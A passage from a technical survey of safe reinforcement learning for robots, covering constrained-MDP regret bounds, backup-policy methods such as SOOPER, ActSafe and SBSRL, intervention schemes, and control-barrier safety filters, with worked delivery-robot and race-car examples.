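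### Why the agent needs a safe policy to start from

Suppose one of two corridors costs ten touches and the other none, the budget is four, and the robot doesn't know which corridor is which. If it takes the left one with probability $p$, its expected cost is $10p$ in one possible building and $10(1-p)$ in the other. At least one of these is 5 or more, so whatever the robot does on its first delivery, it breaks the budget in at least one of the buildings. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a more general result by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve both sublinear regret and safety in every episode, even when there is only one state.

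Stradi and colleagues argue that a safe policy is often easy to find, because in many applications the agent can stay safe by doing nothing. Standing still is usually safe for a delivery robot, but not for a car on a motorway. A designer may also derive a safe policy from the structure of the environment, as the algorithm AlwaysSafe does, but that algorithm has no regret bound.

If no safe policy is known, the agent can look for one and accept some violations on the way. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm CV-OPS does this with two learners, one that tries to reduce violations and one that keeps picking the most violated constraint. The bound on the summed violation doesn't grow with the number of episodes, but it is proportional to $1/\rho^4$, where $\rho$ is the largest slack that any policy has.

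### What "zero violation" covers

In all these theorems, as in Wendl and colleagues' guarantee, zero violation means only that the expected cost of each policy stays within the budget. Another algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, S-OPS, shows how much this still permits. Before each episode, it computes a pessimistic cost $w$ for the policy it would like to try. If $w$ is above the budget, it tosses a biased coin and follows the backup policy for the whole episode with probability

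$$\frac{w-d}{w-d_b}$$

With $w=35$, $d_b=15$ and $d=25$, this probability is one half. The agent then spends about half of its episodes on a policy whose expected cost may be 35 and the other half on one whose expected cost is 15, much like the alternating agent at the start of this section. The alternating agent's summed violation grows by 10 every second episode, while that of S-OPS stays at zero because the theorem uses the expected cost before the coin flip that picks the policy, even though the people in the corridor would notice no difference between the two agents.

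Other works use "zero constraint violation" to describe the final policy only. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy with a slightly tightened budget in a simulator that can start from any state and action. The final policy meets the original budget and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, compared with $1/\varepsilon^5$ for the best earlier method.

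*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* shows that an agent can do as well without such a simulator. If the final policy may exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$, the agent needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is the minimum for learning without any budget. If the final policy must stay within the budget, the number grows by a factor of $H^2/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the slack of the safest policy. This factor is 100 if the slack is a tenth of the episode length $H$. Violations during training are counted only in net terms, so episodes under the budget can offset episodes over it.

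### The best bounds in 2026

A backup policy with little slack slows learning. If a new policy might exceed the budget by 10, S-OPS can try it in half of its episodes when the slack is 10, but in only one out of eleven when the slack is 1. The original regret bound for S-OPS was proportional to $\sqrt K/(d-d_b)^2$ for slacks below 1. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) shows that the same algorithm achieves $\sqrt K/(d-d_b)$, and introduces a new algorithm, MA-OPS, that improves on it.

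MA-OPS first looks for a better backup policy. It computes an optimistic estimate of the largest possible slack $\rho$ and a policy that might achieve it. Because that policy could be unsafe, MA-OPS mixes it with the original backup policy by the same coin toss as S-OPS. The search ends when the agent has a policy whose slack, estimated pessimistically, is at least half the optimistic estimate. S-OPS then takes over with this policy as its backup. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of both phases, and the regret is of order

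$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\rho}+\frac{1}{(d-d_b)\,\rho}$$

Suppose the original slack is 0.01, the largest possible slack is 0.1, and the agent runs a million episodes. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the environment, the regret bound falls from 100,000 to 11,000, including 1,000 from the search. The guarantee holds even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the average costs and transition probabilities stay the same.

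Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve this bound's dependence on $K$ and the two slacks by more than logarithmic factors. To prove this for the second term, they consider two environments that swap the costs of two useful but risky actions. Until the agent knows which environment it is in, it may choose these actions with a total probability of only about $(d-d_b)/\rho$. Each try gives only a little information, proportional to $\rho^2$, so the agent learns at a rate of about $(d-d_b)\rho$ per episode and has to rely on its backup policy in the meantime.

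Similar guarantees now exist for some environments with too many states to list. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the first computationally efficient algorithm with sublinear regret and no violation in any episode for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

For finite environments, the main open question is how regret has to depend on their size. Zuo and Stradi's lower bound doesn't address this because it uses episodes with a single decision among three actions. In their upper bound, the regret from searching for a good backup policy grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the number of states may multiply that regret by eight.

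## How do learned models and backup policies protect training on robots?

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the car practically never returns to exactly the same state, and the counts that work in finite environments don't help. The car needs a model that applies what it learned in one state to similar states and indicates where this is unreliable. The car can then keep a cautious backup policy and check before every action that switching to it would still keep the whole trajectory within the safety constraint. SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues introduced in January 2026, does this in simulation and on a physical race car.

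### A pessimistic forecast of cost

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. SOOPER assumes that

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+\omega_t$$

where $f$ is an unknown function and $\omega_t$ is random noise. Before each episode $n$, the agent fits a model to all the data so far, which gives a best guess $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The theory suits Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty is small near past observations and grows further away. The experiments use an ensemble of neural networks that learn from the same data, and the spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty.

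A function counts as plausible if it stays within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the best guess everywhere. If the model expects the car to be at 2.0 metres after the next step, with an uncertainty of 0.05 and $\beta_n=2$, every position between 1.9 and 2.1 metres is plausible. A truly pessimistic forecast would use the plausible function that makes the backup policy most costly. Searching through all such functions is intractable, so SOOPER simulates only the best guess and adds a surcharge for uncertainty:

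$$Q_n(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big]$$

The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the backup policy from then on. Wendl and colleagues prove that the surcharge covers the worst plausible function if

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{D})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

where $D$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost of a single step. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is there because an error now can change the cost of the whole rest of the trajectory. The noise is in the denominator because it hides small errors. If the car's position varies by ten centimetres anyway, a model that is wrong by a millimetre predicts nearly the same future.

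The proven value of $\lambda$ is very high. With four state variables, $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta=2$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\bar C=1$, it is about 5,900, so an uncertainty of 0.001 adds about 6 to the cost of every step. Few actions would pass under a budget of five touches. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as an adjustable setting. When they varied it on a task with a pole on a cart, higher values reliably kept the cost within its limit but earned somewhat less reward.

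### One episode, step by step

At each step, the learned policy $\pi_n$ proposes an action. SOOPER adds the cost already incurred to the forecast for that action:

$$\Phi_t=\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)$$

If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over for the rest of the episode. The first term serves the same purpose as the remaining budget in Sauté RL, but here the agent also reserves enough of the budget for its escape.

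Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of five touches, its backup policy is a slow crawl along the middle of the corridor, and costs are not discounted. The table shows four moments in one delivery. The forecast covers the proposed action followed by a crawl for the rest of the way.

| Place | Touches so far | Forecast touches | Surcharge | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post room | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | learned policy |
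| Busy corridor | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | learned policy |
| Trolleys | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 4.3 | learned policy |
| Canteen door | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | backup policy |

The robot has rarely been near the canteen, so the margin added for uncertainty is large there and raises the total above five. The robot crawls the rest of the way, touches one more chair and finishes with three touches. Without the margin, the total would have been 3.5, so the robot probably could have gone in.

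The robot may get into the canteen on another delivery. If it arrives after only one touch, the total is 4.5 and the check allows it to enter. Data from nearby places also lower the surcharge. If the surcharge falls to 0.8, the robot can enter even after two touches.

The robot makes its forecast for the backup policy, crawling, because the learned policy may be unreliable later in the trip. It only needs to know that it can take one more step with the learned policy and then crawl the rest of the way to the addressee without violating the constraint. DOPE, by contrast, chooses a policy for the whole episode in advance and cannot switch partway through.

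### Planning in an environment that ends at a handover

The learned policy improves by practising in the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. Wendl and colleagues change this simulated environment so that an episode ends as soon as the handover rule would switch to the backup policy. The agent then receives one final reward, a pessimistic estimate of what the backup policy would earn from there on.

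Suppose a crawl from the canteen door would earn a reward of 3, while a different route would earn 8 without triggering a handover. Heading for the canteen ends the simulated episode with a reward of 3, so the agent learns to take the other route. If no better safe route exists, the agent should accept the 3. The simulated problem has no separate cost constraint, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it without a Lagrange multiplier.

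When Wendl and colleagues removed the endings, the policy got no signal that it was triggering handovers. Its costs stayed high on the cart-and-pole and race car tasks, and it didn't reach the best safe performance. With the endings, the number of handovers fell during training.

The planner also adds a bonus to the reward in proportion to $\|\sigma_n(s,a)\|$, which encourages the agent to visit places where the model is uncertain. Such places may offer more reward than the model predicts. Data from them also reduce the surcharge, so that more policies can run without a handover, and this is a reason to visit them even when the expected reward is low. On the cart-and-pole task, regret was lowest with an intermediate bonus, because a small one left the agent exploring too little and a large one wasted episodes.

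### What the two theorems cover

The first theorem guarantees, with high probability, that every training episode meets the budget on expected cost. It assumes Gaussian noise, and dynamics, rewards and costs that change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. The dynamics must also be simple enough, in a precise mathematical sense, for a model with a known kernel (a measure of similarity between states) to learn them. The true dynamics must remain among the plausible functions throughout, and the backup policy must meet the budget under every function that is plausible at the start.

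The argument for the handover rule is convincing if transitions are nearly deterministic. With substantial noise, the rule can exceed the expected budget even with a perfect model. Suppose a doorway leads with equal probability to a clear corridor, where the crawl costs nothing, or to a crowded one, where it costs 8. The forecast cost of going through is 4, within the budget of 5. If the corridor is crowded, the backup policy takes over and the delivery costs 8. If it is clear, the robot has incurred no cost, so a second doorway of the same kind passes the same check. With two such doorways, three in four deliveries cost 8, so the average cost is 6, which exceeds the budget.

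The proof bounds the expected cost separately for continuing and for handing over. But the noise determines which case occurs, and handovers tend to follow bad luck. Gaussian noise can cause the same problem if it determines which corridor the robot ends up in. Brahmanage and Kumar's rule for random costs avoids this problem by reducing the allowance after good luck. Under their rule, the robot would have only 1 unit left in the clear corridor, too little for the second doorway.

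The second theorem bounds the regret over $N$ episodes by a multiple of

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most that about $N\log N$ observations can reveal about the dynamics. For very smooth functions $\Gamma$ grows so slowly that the average regret per episode tends to zero. If $\Gamma$ grows as a power of $N$, this holds only for powers below 1/7.

Wendl and colleagues consider a bound on cumulative regret an improvement on guarantees that cover only the final policy, because it also limits how badly the agent performs while learning. But the bound has enormous constants, including a factor that depends on how much the backup policy varies its actions. With two controls that range from −1 to 1 and a spread of 0.5, the exponential part of that factor is about nine million, and the bound contains the square of this number.

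The regret theorem also assumes that the best safe policy stays strictly below the budget, even if only slightly. Fan and colleagues proved that the best policy normally uses the whole budget whenever the budget matters. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing against a good policy that leaves some margin, and the bound grows as that margin shrinks.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

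In the main simulated tests, the agent first learned a cautious policy under slightly wrong physics and then continued learning under the true physics. The five tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, walking with a two-legged robot, walking with a humanoid, navigating among hazards and driving a race car. The differences in physics included pole length, friction and motor strength. For the race car, the first simulator ignored the interaction between tyres and ground.

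Wendl and colleagues trained the cautious policies by varying the simulator's physics at random and raising the cost wherever the variants predicted different next states. All the competing methods started from the same policies. SOOPER kept its average cost within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. Wherever a competing method also stayed within the limit, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. The cost figures are averages over 128 trajectories, so single trajectories may have exceeded the limit.

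In a test of image-based control, the agent had to swing up and balance a pole using three successive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. A pretrained encoder compressed the images into a short list of numbers, and the dynamics model predicted how these numbers would change. SOOPER stayed within its limit and came close to the best performance.

In another test, on a navigation task, the backup policy was trained on two million recorded transitions instead of in a simulator. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and collected more reward than the other methods as it continued learning online.

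Wendl and colleagues also compared backup policies in a navigation task, where they halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. SOOPER used a policy for the larger goal as its backup, while a competing agent started from the same policy but braked whenever it needed to escape. Braking was safe but slowed learning. Agents that learned their main policy from scratch failed within 200 episodes, whichever backup they used. A good starting policy therefore helps an agent find reward as well as stay safe.

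The most relevant experiment for robots used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and in the cameras that tracked it. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes counted for more, and leaving the arena also incurred a cost. The backup policy came from a simulator. Over five runs, the reward roughly doubled while the measured cost stayed within its limit throughout. Learning took place on the physical car, unlike in the robot tests of robust safe gradient flow.

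The car also improved safely when its backup policy was learned from 25,000 transitions recorded on the real track. Collecting this data took only about ten minutes of driving, but the policy from the simulator controlled the car during that time, so the second test still depended indirectly on the simulator.

### ActSafe

SOOPER gathers information and optimizes reward at the same time. ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) first gathers information for a fixed number of episodes, running whichever safe policy is expected to visit the most uncertain states, regardless of the task reward. It then optimizes reward.

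It needs at least one policy that is safe from the start, a calibrated model, and assumptions about smoothness and noise similar to SOOPER's. It then expands the set of safe policies by adding similar ones. Suppose a known safe policy has a pessimistic cost of 3 and the budget is 5. A new policy can join the set if its behaviour is similar enough to add at most 2 to that cost. Once more data lower the pessimistic cost to 2, policies that might add up to 3 can also join. The best policy may be several such expansions away, so an agent that pursues only reward can get stuck.

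The theorem guarantees with high probability that the expected cost is within the budget in every episode and the final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one that this process can reach. The required number of exploratory episodes grows at least as fast as $T^6/\varepsilon^2$ for episodes of $T$ steps, so doubling the episode length requires at least 64 times as many. The theorem doesn't limit the reward lost during these episodes.

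Using Gaussian processes as its learned model, ActSafe explored a pendulum task and a cart-and-pole task for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that used only the model's best estimate, ignoring its uncertainty, was unsafe on both tasks. But ActSafe's pessimism about uncertain predictions lowered its final reward.

The results on image-based navigation are weaker evidence of safe exploration because every agent began with 200,000 steps of data collection during which costs didn't count. This period is similar, according to As and colleagues, to learning under supervision in a controlled setting. Afterward, ActSafe broke its limits far less than the competing methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them. On tasks where only reaching the goal earned a reward, ActSafe did much better than an agent that pursued reward from the start.

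### Sampling-Based Safe RL

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) replaced the surcharge with a direct test. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ complete dynamics functions at random from the model and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within a slightly reduced budget under every one of them. For example, if a policy's expected costs under three sampled functions are 3, 4 and 6 and the reduced budget is 4.5, SBSRL rejects the policy because 6 exceeds the budget, even though the average is about 4.3.

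Exploration is also a constraint, so there is no exploration bonus to tune. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among the safe policies that visit states whose total uncertainty exceeds a minimum. If the most rewarding safe policy already exceeds that minimum, the constraint has no effect. Exploration ends when no safe policy can reach the minimum.

The prior knowledge is again a model with a known limit on its error and at least one policy that stays below the budget by some margin under every function that is plausible at the start. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy during training then meets the budget on expected cost. The algorithm stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach from the starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. A better safe policy may lie beyond an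 unsafe region that the agent cannot cross.

The guarantee requires at least one sampled function to be extremely close to the true function. With four state variables, 100 steps, noise of 0.1, costs of at most 1 per step and a starting margin of 1, the error must be below 0.000005 everywhere. The guarantee can also require a huge number of samples. If the limit on the model's error, measured in the kernel's norm, is 3, the formula gives about 200 million samples for a 5% failure probability, before accounting for how close the match must be. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large but report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

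On the pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within its limit in every episode and came close to the best reward, while a version that used only the best-guess model did not stay safe. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration. To test the method on a race car controlled at 60 Hz, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of neural networks, which they first trained on recorded drives. In three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its limit. Ignoring disagreement within the ensemble led to higher costs.

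### Interventions during training

Two earlier methods let an ordinary learning algorithm run and interrupt it before a dangerous action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduced SAILR, which limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, such as falling over. SAILR compares each proposed action with what the backup policy would do in the same state. Suppose the backup policy is to crawl, which has a 1% chance of ending in a fall, and the proposed action raises this to 4%. The increase of 3 percentage points exceeds a threshold of 2, so the backup policy takes over. The learning algorithm records this as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1.

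Unlike SOOPER, which tracks accumulated cost, SAILR doesn't track the risk the agent has already taken, so many small increases can add up. The total added risk can be as high as the threshold divided by $1-\gamma$, by the advantage formula in the discussion of CPO. With $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of 0.1 percentage points allows up to 10 percentage points of added risk.

The method requires little prior knowledge. The designer must know which states are unsafe, have a backup policy that is safe from the starting state, and be able to estimate how much riskier an action is than that policy. The dynamics don't have to be smooth. If the learning algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for the modified problem, the final policy is at most $\varepsilon$ more likely to fail than the backup policy, even without interventions. Its reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

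$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P+\varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100. If $P$ is 1%, the loss from interventions is at most 2, but if $P$ is 50%, the bound says nothing. Wendl and colleagues criticise the theory for not showing when $P$ becomes small.

In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues found that SAILR produced a small fraction as many unsafe trajectories during training as standard methods, and that its final policies performed well without interventions. SOOPER adopts the idea of ending the episode, but replaces the fixed penalty with an estimate of the reward the backup policy would collect.

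*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) introduces MASE, which requires a more drastic escape, an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state. MASE limits the cost of each action, and this limit may change during the episode. The agent may choose only actions whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is within the current limit, and it triggers the stop if it reaches a state with no such action. If the limit is the remaining budget, MASE enforces an almost-sure trajectory budget, but it doesn't cover budgets on expected cost.

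MASE then penalizes the action that led to the dead end by $c/\Gamma_{\min}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\Gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest uncertainty among the available actions. With $c=1$, the penalty is 2 if the uncertainty is 0.5 and 20 if it is 0.05. Penalties are small early in training, when uncertainty is high and stops are often false alarms. As the estimates improve, MASE recalculates the old penalties.

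With high probability, MASE keeps every action within its limit if the uncertainty estimates are valid and the emergency stop is always available. Wachi and colleagues also prove that one version, with a simple family of cost functions, is near-optimal. A more practical version combines a Gaussian process for safety with a neural network for reward. In grid worlds and Safety Gym, MASE earned more reward than competing methods without any violation during training.

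### Is the uncertainty right?

Every method here fails if the learned model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. The proofs for SOOPER, ActSafe and SBSRL rule this out by assuming a known limit on how complicated the dynamics are, but this limit can't be measured directly on a robot. An ensemble of neural networks has no such guarantee. If none of the recorded drives included a wet floor, the networks may all predict that the car will grip, and the penalty for uncertainty will be too low there.

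The experiments at least show that imperfect estimates of uncertainty are much better than none, since the versions of ActSafe and SBSRL that ignored uncertainty were unsafe. SOOPER also coped with noise that its theory doesn't cover. When Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands between −1 and 1, SOOPER stayed within its limits on all five simulated tasks, although its backup policies had been trained without this noise.

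Prediction errors build up over long forecasts. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, also check actions in a learned model, but without a safety proof. Checking every state in a simulated run of 10 to 20 steps made their training less stable and less safe, partly because of these errors, so they check one randomly chosen step instead. At 60 Hz, 20 steps last a third of a second. SOOPER can look further ahead because it trains a critic to estimate the long-run cost, but Gao and colleagues found that critics can underestimate cost too.

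A model also needs data before it can predict danger. Gorbov and colleagues start with 30,000 random steps, and ActSafe's navigation tests start with 200,000 steps in which costs don't count. A physical robot could do more damage during this period than in the rest of training, unless the data come from a simulator or a careful human driver.

### Is the backup policy safe where the robot needs it?

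A backup policy of crawling along the middle of the corridor is safe for a robot starting in the post room, but it may not be safe for one already moving fast beside a staircase. SAILR requires the backup policy to be safe only from the starting state, and its rule prevents the agent from taking actions that make the situation much worse than the backup policy would. SOOPER's regret theorem makes the stronger assumption that, from every state, the backup policy incurs no more safety cost than the best safe policy would.

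SOOPER stays safe even if the backup policy incurs a higher cost than this from some states, because a high forecast triggers an earlier handover. But the agent may never reach the best policy. Wendl and colleagues note that it then converges to the best policy among those from which the backup policy can still take over within the budget. If the crawl can't get through a crowd without five touches, the robot will never learn to take a shortcut through a crowd, even if a more agile policy could get through with two touches.

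Designers can train a backup policy without knowing the task. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) let an agent practise in a controlled setting where accidents don't matter. The agent observes only costs and earns a bonus for moving to new places. The trained agent then serves as a guide, collecting the first data on the real task while a second policy learns from it. Yang and colleagues prove that the guide stays safe if the budget it trained with was no higher than the real one and every action has the same expected future cost in both settings. The second condition is very strict. SOOPER's backup policies tolerate some mismatch, but the designer still has to estimate beforehand how large it might be.

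### Who brings the robot back?

All of these methods divide learning into episodes and assume that the agent starts each one from a suitable state. Somebody or something has to return the race car to the start. The cost function doesn't include what happens on the way back, and a person who has to walk onto the track may be at greater risk than the car.

MASE depends on resets most directly, because its emergency stop must work from any state. Wendl and colleagues object that this amounts to being able to stop time. A robot arm can often freeze safely, but a car at full speed or a drone in the air can't. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention may be too expensive in some applications, and suggest that the agent could learn a policy for returning to the start.

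SOOPER needs the episode to end, although it doesn't need to stop instantly. Once the backup policy takes over, it stays in control until the reset. If a robot never reset, the learned policy would never act again after the first handover. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both list learning without resets as an open problem.

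## When does a limit at every step serve better?

Suppose a robot knocks somebody down the stairs in one delivery out of a hundred. If each fall has a cost of 1 and the budget is an average cost of 0.01 per delivery, the robot is within its budget. At 50 deliveries a day, it injures somebody every two days on average. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to budgets on expected cost for this reason and require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be zero.

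Some constraints also don't depend on a running total. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only on a stable surface. The robot must meet this condition every time, however many glasses it has already put down properly.

A designer could instead set the trajectory budget to zero. Since costs are never negative, this forbids the same behaviour as a limit of zero on every step, but the two differ in practice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that in an episode of thousands of steps, it is hard to tell from the total cost which actions were at fault. By contrast, a robot can check a per-step limit before it moves.

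### How a safety filter changes an action

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones, sometimes by switching to a backup policy, as SOOPER does. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. The designer chooses a function $h(q)$ of the robot's position $q$ that is negative in unsafe places and zero or positive elsewhere. The robot's velocity $v$ must then satisfy

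$$\nabla h(q)^{\top}v\ge-\alpha\,h(q)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The robot may approach danger, but more and more slowly as it gets closer.

Suppose the delivery robot drives straight at a glass door, and $h$ is its distance from the door. The condition becomes $v\le\alpha h$. With $\alpha=0.5$ per second and a policy that always proposes 1.5 metres per second, the filter does the following:

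| Distance from the door | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

When the robot can also move sideways, the filter picks the permitted velocity closest to the proposed one. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a formula for this that needs no optimisation software. If the proposed velocity $v$ breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with

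$$v_{\text{safe}}=v-\frac{\alpha h+\nabla h^{\top}v}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\,\nabla h$$

This removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle and leaves sideways motion unchanged.

A controller that acts every $\Delta t$ seconds keeps at least a fraction $1-\alpha\Delta t$ of its distance from the door at each step. At intervals of 0.1 seconds, that fraction is 95%. At intervals of three seconds, a robot one metre away would drive 1.5 metres and go through the glass. Curved barriers add a further error, which Yang and colleagues prove shrinks faster than the interval.

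The example also assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. Suppose its brakes can slow it by only 0.5 metres per second every second. From 1.5 metres per second, it needs 2.25 metres to stop. With $\alpha=2$, the filter would start slowing the robot only 0.75 metres from the door, which is too late. With $\alpha=1/3$, the brakes can slow the robot as quickly as the rule requires, but the filter starts slowing it at 4.5 metres, twice the distance it needs.

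### Training with a filter and then removing it

A policy that always has a filter may never learn to be safe without it. CBF-RL therefore filters actions during training and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. It removes the filter after training, because a humanoid robot has little spare computing power and only noisy estimates of its own state. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) takes a similar approach and limits the violations that the unfiltered actions would have caused.

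Yang and colleagues first tested CBF-RL on a simple navigation task with 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal without a collision.

| Used in training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with only a filter did worse than an agent with no safety training. Almost all of the final policy's safety seems to come from the penalty, since adding the filter raised the success rate by less than one percentage point. That gain grew to about four points when the simulation randomly disturbed the agent's motion. The filter's clearer benefit was preventing collisions during training.

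The method also trained the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, with one barrier for the distance to obstacles and another for the distance between the swinging foot and the next stair. The physical robot then ran without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have led to a collision, and it climbed wooden and concrete stairs without seeing them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps, where a robot trained without the barrier caught its foot and stumbled. These are demonstrations without failure rates, and there is no guarantee without the filter.

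### Does filtering reduce the final reward?

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not limit what the agent can achieve, although many researchers have assumed that it does. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, defined by the largest set of states in which the agent can remain without ever failing. The filter replaces an action only if it might take the agent out of this set.

Any learning algorithm is then safe throughout training, and an algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter in place, because it can treat the filter as part of the environment. The filter makes every proposed action safe in effect and leaves every safe action available, so the best safe behaviour remains possible. If the learned policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward achievable with the filter, the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$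 of the reward of the best policy that never fails.

The theorem requires that every episode start inside the safe set, that the environment and the filter not change over time, that rewards be bounded, and that a perfect filter exist. If random disturbances can push the robot any distance, however rarely, the safe set may be empty because no state stays safe forever. The filter must also stay in place after training, which CBF-RL does not require.

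Few practical filters are perfect. The barrier that slows the robot 4.5 metres from the door, when 2.25 would do, wastes time on every delivery, and the theorem doesn't limit that loss. The theorem also makes its comparison only with safe policies, so an agent without a filter may earn more reward by taking risks.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters with a simulated car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. With this filter, there were no violations in any of the five training runs per task. The other filter used a learned estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary algorithm whose episodes ended at each violation. With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as with the other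 two methods. The counts exclude the filters' own training, which also took place in the simulator.

### What a filter has to know

The main objection to filters is that they require extensive prior knowledge of the robot and its surroundings. Zhao and colleagues conclude in their survey that barrier methods need substantial prior knowledge and explore less because they keep the agent in a smaller region. One method they review assumes approximate equations of motion and a statistical model with accurate uncertainty estimates for the remaining dynamics. Oh and colleagues say that computing the largest safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, so they used learned approximations.

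Another objection is that some harms become unacceptable only when they add up. Each start of a motor, for example, wears its gears slightly and uses a little energy. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting energy use over whole episodes and accidents at each step.

A designer can enforce a discounted budget $d$ by limiting the expected cost of every step to $(1-\gamma)d$, since the discount factors add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang and colleagues note that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. With $d=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 0.05 touches per step, so the robot could never pass a doorway where it has a 10% chance of touching something, even if it touched nothing anywhere else. The per-step limit rules out behavior that the total budget allows, and a threshold equal to the remaining budget would avoid this.

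### Learning to respect a limit at every step

Without a model, the agent has to learn the limit from experience. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider it impossible to guarantee safety at every step during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Their method, SCPO, instead limits the expected value of the highest cost in a trajectory.

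A maximum is not a sum, so standard methods can't handle it directly. SCPO adds the highest cost so far, $M_t$, to the state and charges only for new records:

$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0)$$

SCPO counts only the amount by which each step's cost exceeds the highest cost so far. Costs of 1, 3, 2 and 5 therefore count as 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to 5, the highest cost. SCPO can then use small policy updates like those of CPO, with a margin for the error in predicting the new policy's cost. Most of the counted amounts are zero, which makes them hard for a critic to learn, so SCPO discards many of the zeros from the critic's training data.

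The guarantee still covers only an average over trajectories. If a robot incurs a cost of 100 at one step in every hundredth delivery, and no other costs, its expected maximum cost is 1. If the cost is 1 for any touch and 0 otherwise, the expected maximum is the probability that a delivery includes a touch, so the limit is a chance constraint. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible in use. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, 2024) gives a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability.

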